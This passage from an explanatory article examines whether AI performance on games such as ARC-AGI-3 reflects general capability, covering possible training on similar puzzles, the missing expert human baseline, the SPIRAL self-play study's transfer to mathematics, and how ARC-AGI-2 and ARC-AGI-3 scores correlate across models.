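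Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could get a model to generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on those that worked. Repeating this millions of times would make private puzzles much more familiar. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, its earlier static puzzle tests. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated the numbers in a puzzle into colours, although the prompt never mentioned the colour code.

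Outsiders can't easily tell how much such training contributed to the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. The private games share few mechanics with the public ones, so memorising the public games wouldn't be enough. But extensive practice on similar games could still help.

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and every action has a predictable effect. Success at them is therefore much better evidence that an AI can learn small games in general than that it can run a company or do original research.

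### What is lost without experts?

Nobody has spent years mastering ARC-AGI-3's games, so we don't know how well the best human could play them. The human baseline comes from people playing a game for the first time, usually for a few minutes. A program that beats that baseline has reached roughly the middle of the successful beginners, whereas a chess program that beats Carlsen has passed every human player.

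The lack of experts also makes weaknesses harder to find, because ARC-AGI-3 has no opponents who could look for a flaw like KataGo's vulnerability to ring attacks.

ARC-AGI-3 scores cannot exceed 100%, and eight months after its release, the benchmark could no longer separate the best models by much. Harder games would help, but a community of human experts would defeat the purpose of testing models on unfamiliar games, because models could learn from any strategy guides people wrote.

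### Can language models learn other skills from games?

Researchers can test directly whether skill at games transfers by training a language model on games and then giving it other tasks. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. Copies of the same model played each other and received a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training made successful responses more likely.

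In some games, one player has an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore subtracted the average reward for that game and position from each result. Without this correction, the model eventually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

They then gave the models eight tests without further training. Six were in mathematics, one covered graduate-level science and one covered many academic subjects. For comparison, they also trained models to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model. The table shows the average scores in percent.

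| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains of 8 to 10.5 percentage points in the first three models are large for such simple games. Kuhn poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model's average to 43.4%, so the other two games added only about one point. The choice of opponent also mattered, since the model collapsed when trained against random opponents, and improved at first but then levelled off when trained against a fixed one.

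These controls make it unlikely that just any training on games would have helped as much. But the gains might come partly from the models learning to use abilities they already had. The first three are base models, not yet trained to follow instructions, and may lose many points by answering badly. The other two had already received more of this training and gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

At Pig Dice, which was not one of the three training games, the untrained base model won 0.2% of its games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a model with ordinary instruction training won 97.6%. Across six games, the instruction-trained model averaged 57.6%, close to the 59.5% averaged by the model trained on all three training games. Some of what looks like strategic skill may therefore just be the ability to give a usable answer.

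Liu and colleagues looked for a more direct explanation in the models' written reasoning. They had GPT-4.1 classify 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. These results fit the idea that useful habits carry over from games to mathematics. But mathematics problems often require working through separate cases anyway, so the similar percentages don't prove that the models learned to do so from games.

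A better control would be another copy of each model, trained for just as long on a simple task that has right and wrong answers but isn't a game. If that copy improved as much, training on games would have no special benefit. Most studies of chess lessons also lacked this kind of control.

In "Play to Generalize" (2025), Xie and colleagues used visual games such as Snake to train a model that can interpret images. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that training on single-player games can also improve mathematical reasoning. *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on SPIRAL, is an attempt to make the learned reasoning more transferable. There seems to be room for improvement, because SPIRAL gives a trick that works only in tic-tac-toe the same reward as reasoning that would be useful elsewhere.

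### Do game results track other benchmarks?

If skill at games reflects general capability, models that do well at games should also do well on other tests. ARC Prize's results allow a small comparison. Between 7 October and 17 November 2026, it listed nine models with scores on both ARC-AGI-2, which uses static puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3, which uses games:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---:|---:|
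| GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | 57.5% | 0.42% |

The rank correlation across all nine models is 0.88, where 1 would mean the same order on both tests. But among the five weaker models it is only 0.30, so most of the agreement comes from the large gap between the leaders and the rest. That gap is also much wider on the games, where Inkling 2 Small is about 95 points behind Gemini 4 Argon, compared with less than ten points on the puzzles.

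Both tests come from the same organisation and use coloured grids, so they are not a strong check on wider ability. Comparisons with broader tests are harder to find, but TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. On Artificial Analysis's programming index, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 53, no better than GPT-6 Astra. Some users also complained that GPT-6.2 Astra repeated steps or stopped to ask strange questions during long tasks.

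These results show that the best model at ARC-AGI-3 is not necessarily the best at other work. They are weak evidence against a more general relationship between ARC-AGI-3 scores and performance at other work, because the leading models' ARC-AGI-3 scores are too close together to rank the models reliably.

Even a high correlation across many models could be misleading. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so chess ratings might rise with programming scores even if neither skill helped with the other. Researchers would have to compare models of similar age, size and training cost, and check whether the models that played better still did better on other tasks. They would also need to know which models had trained on the games, as Ma and colleagues' Go model had.
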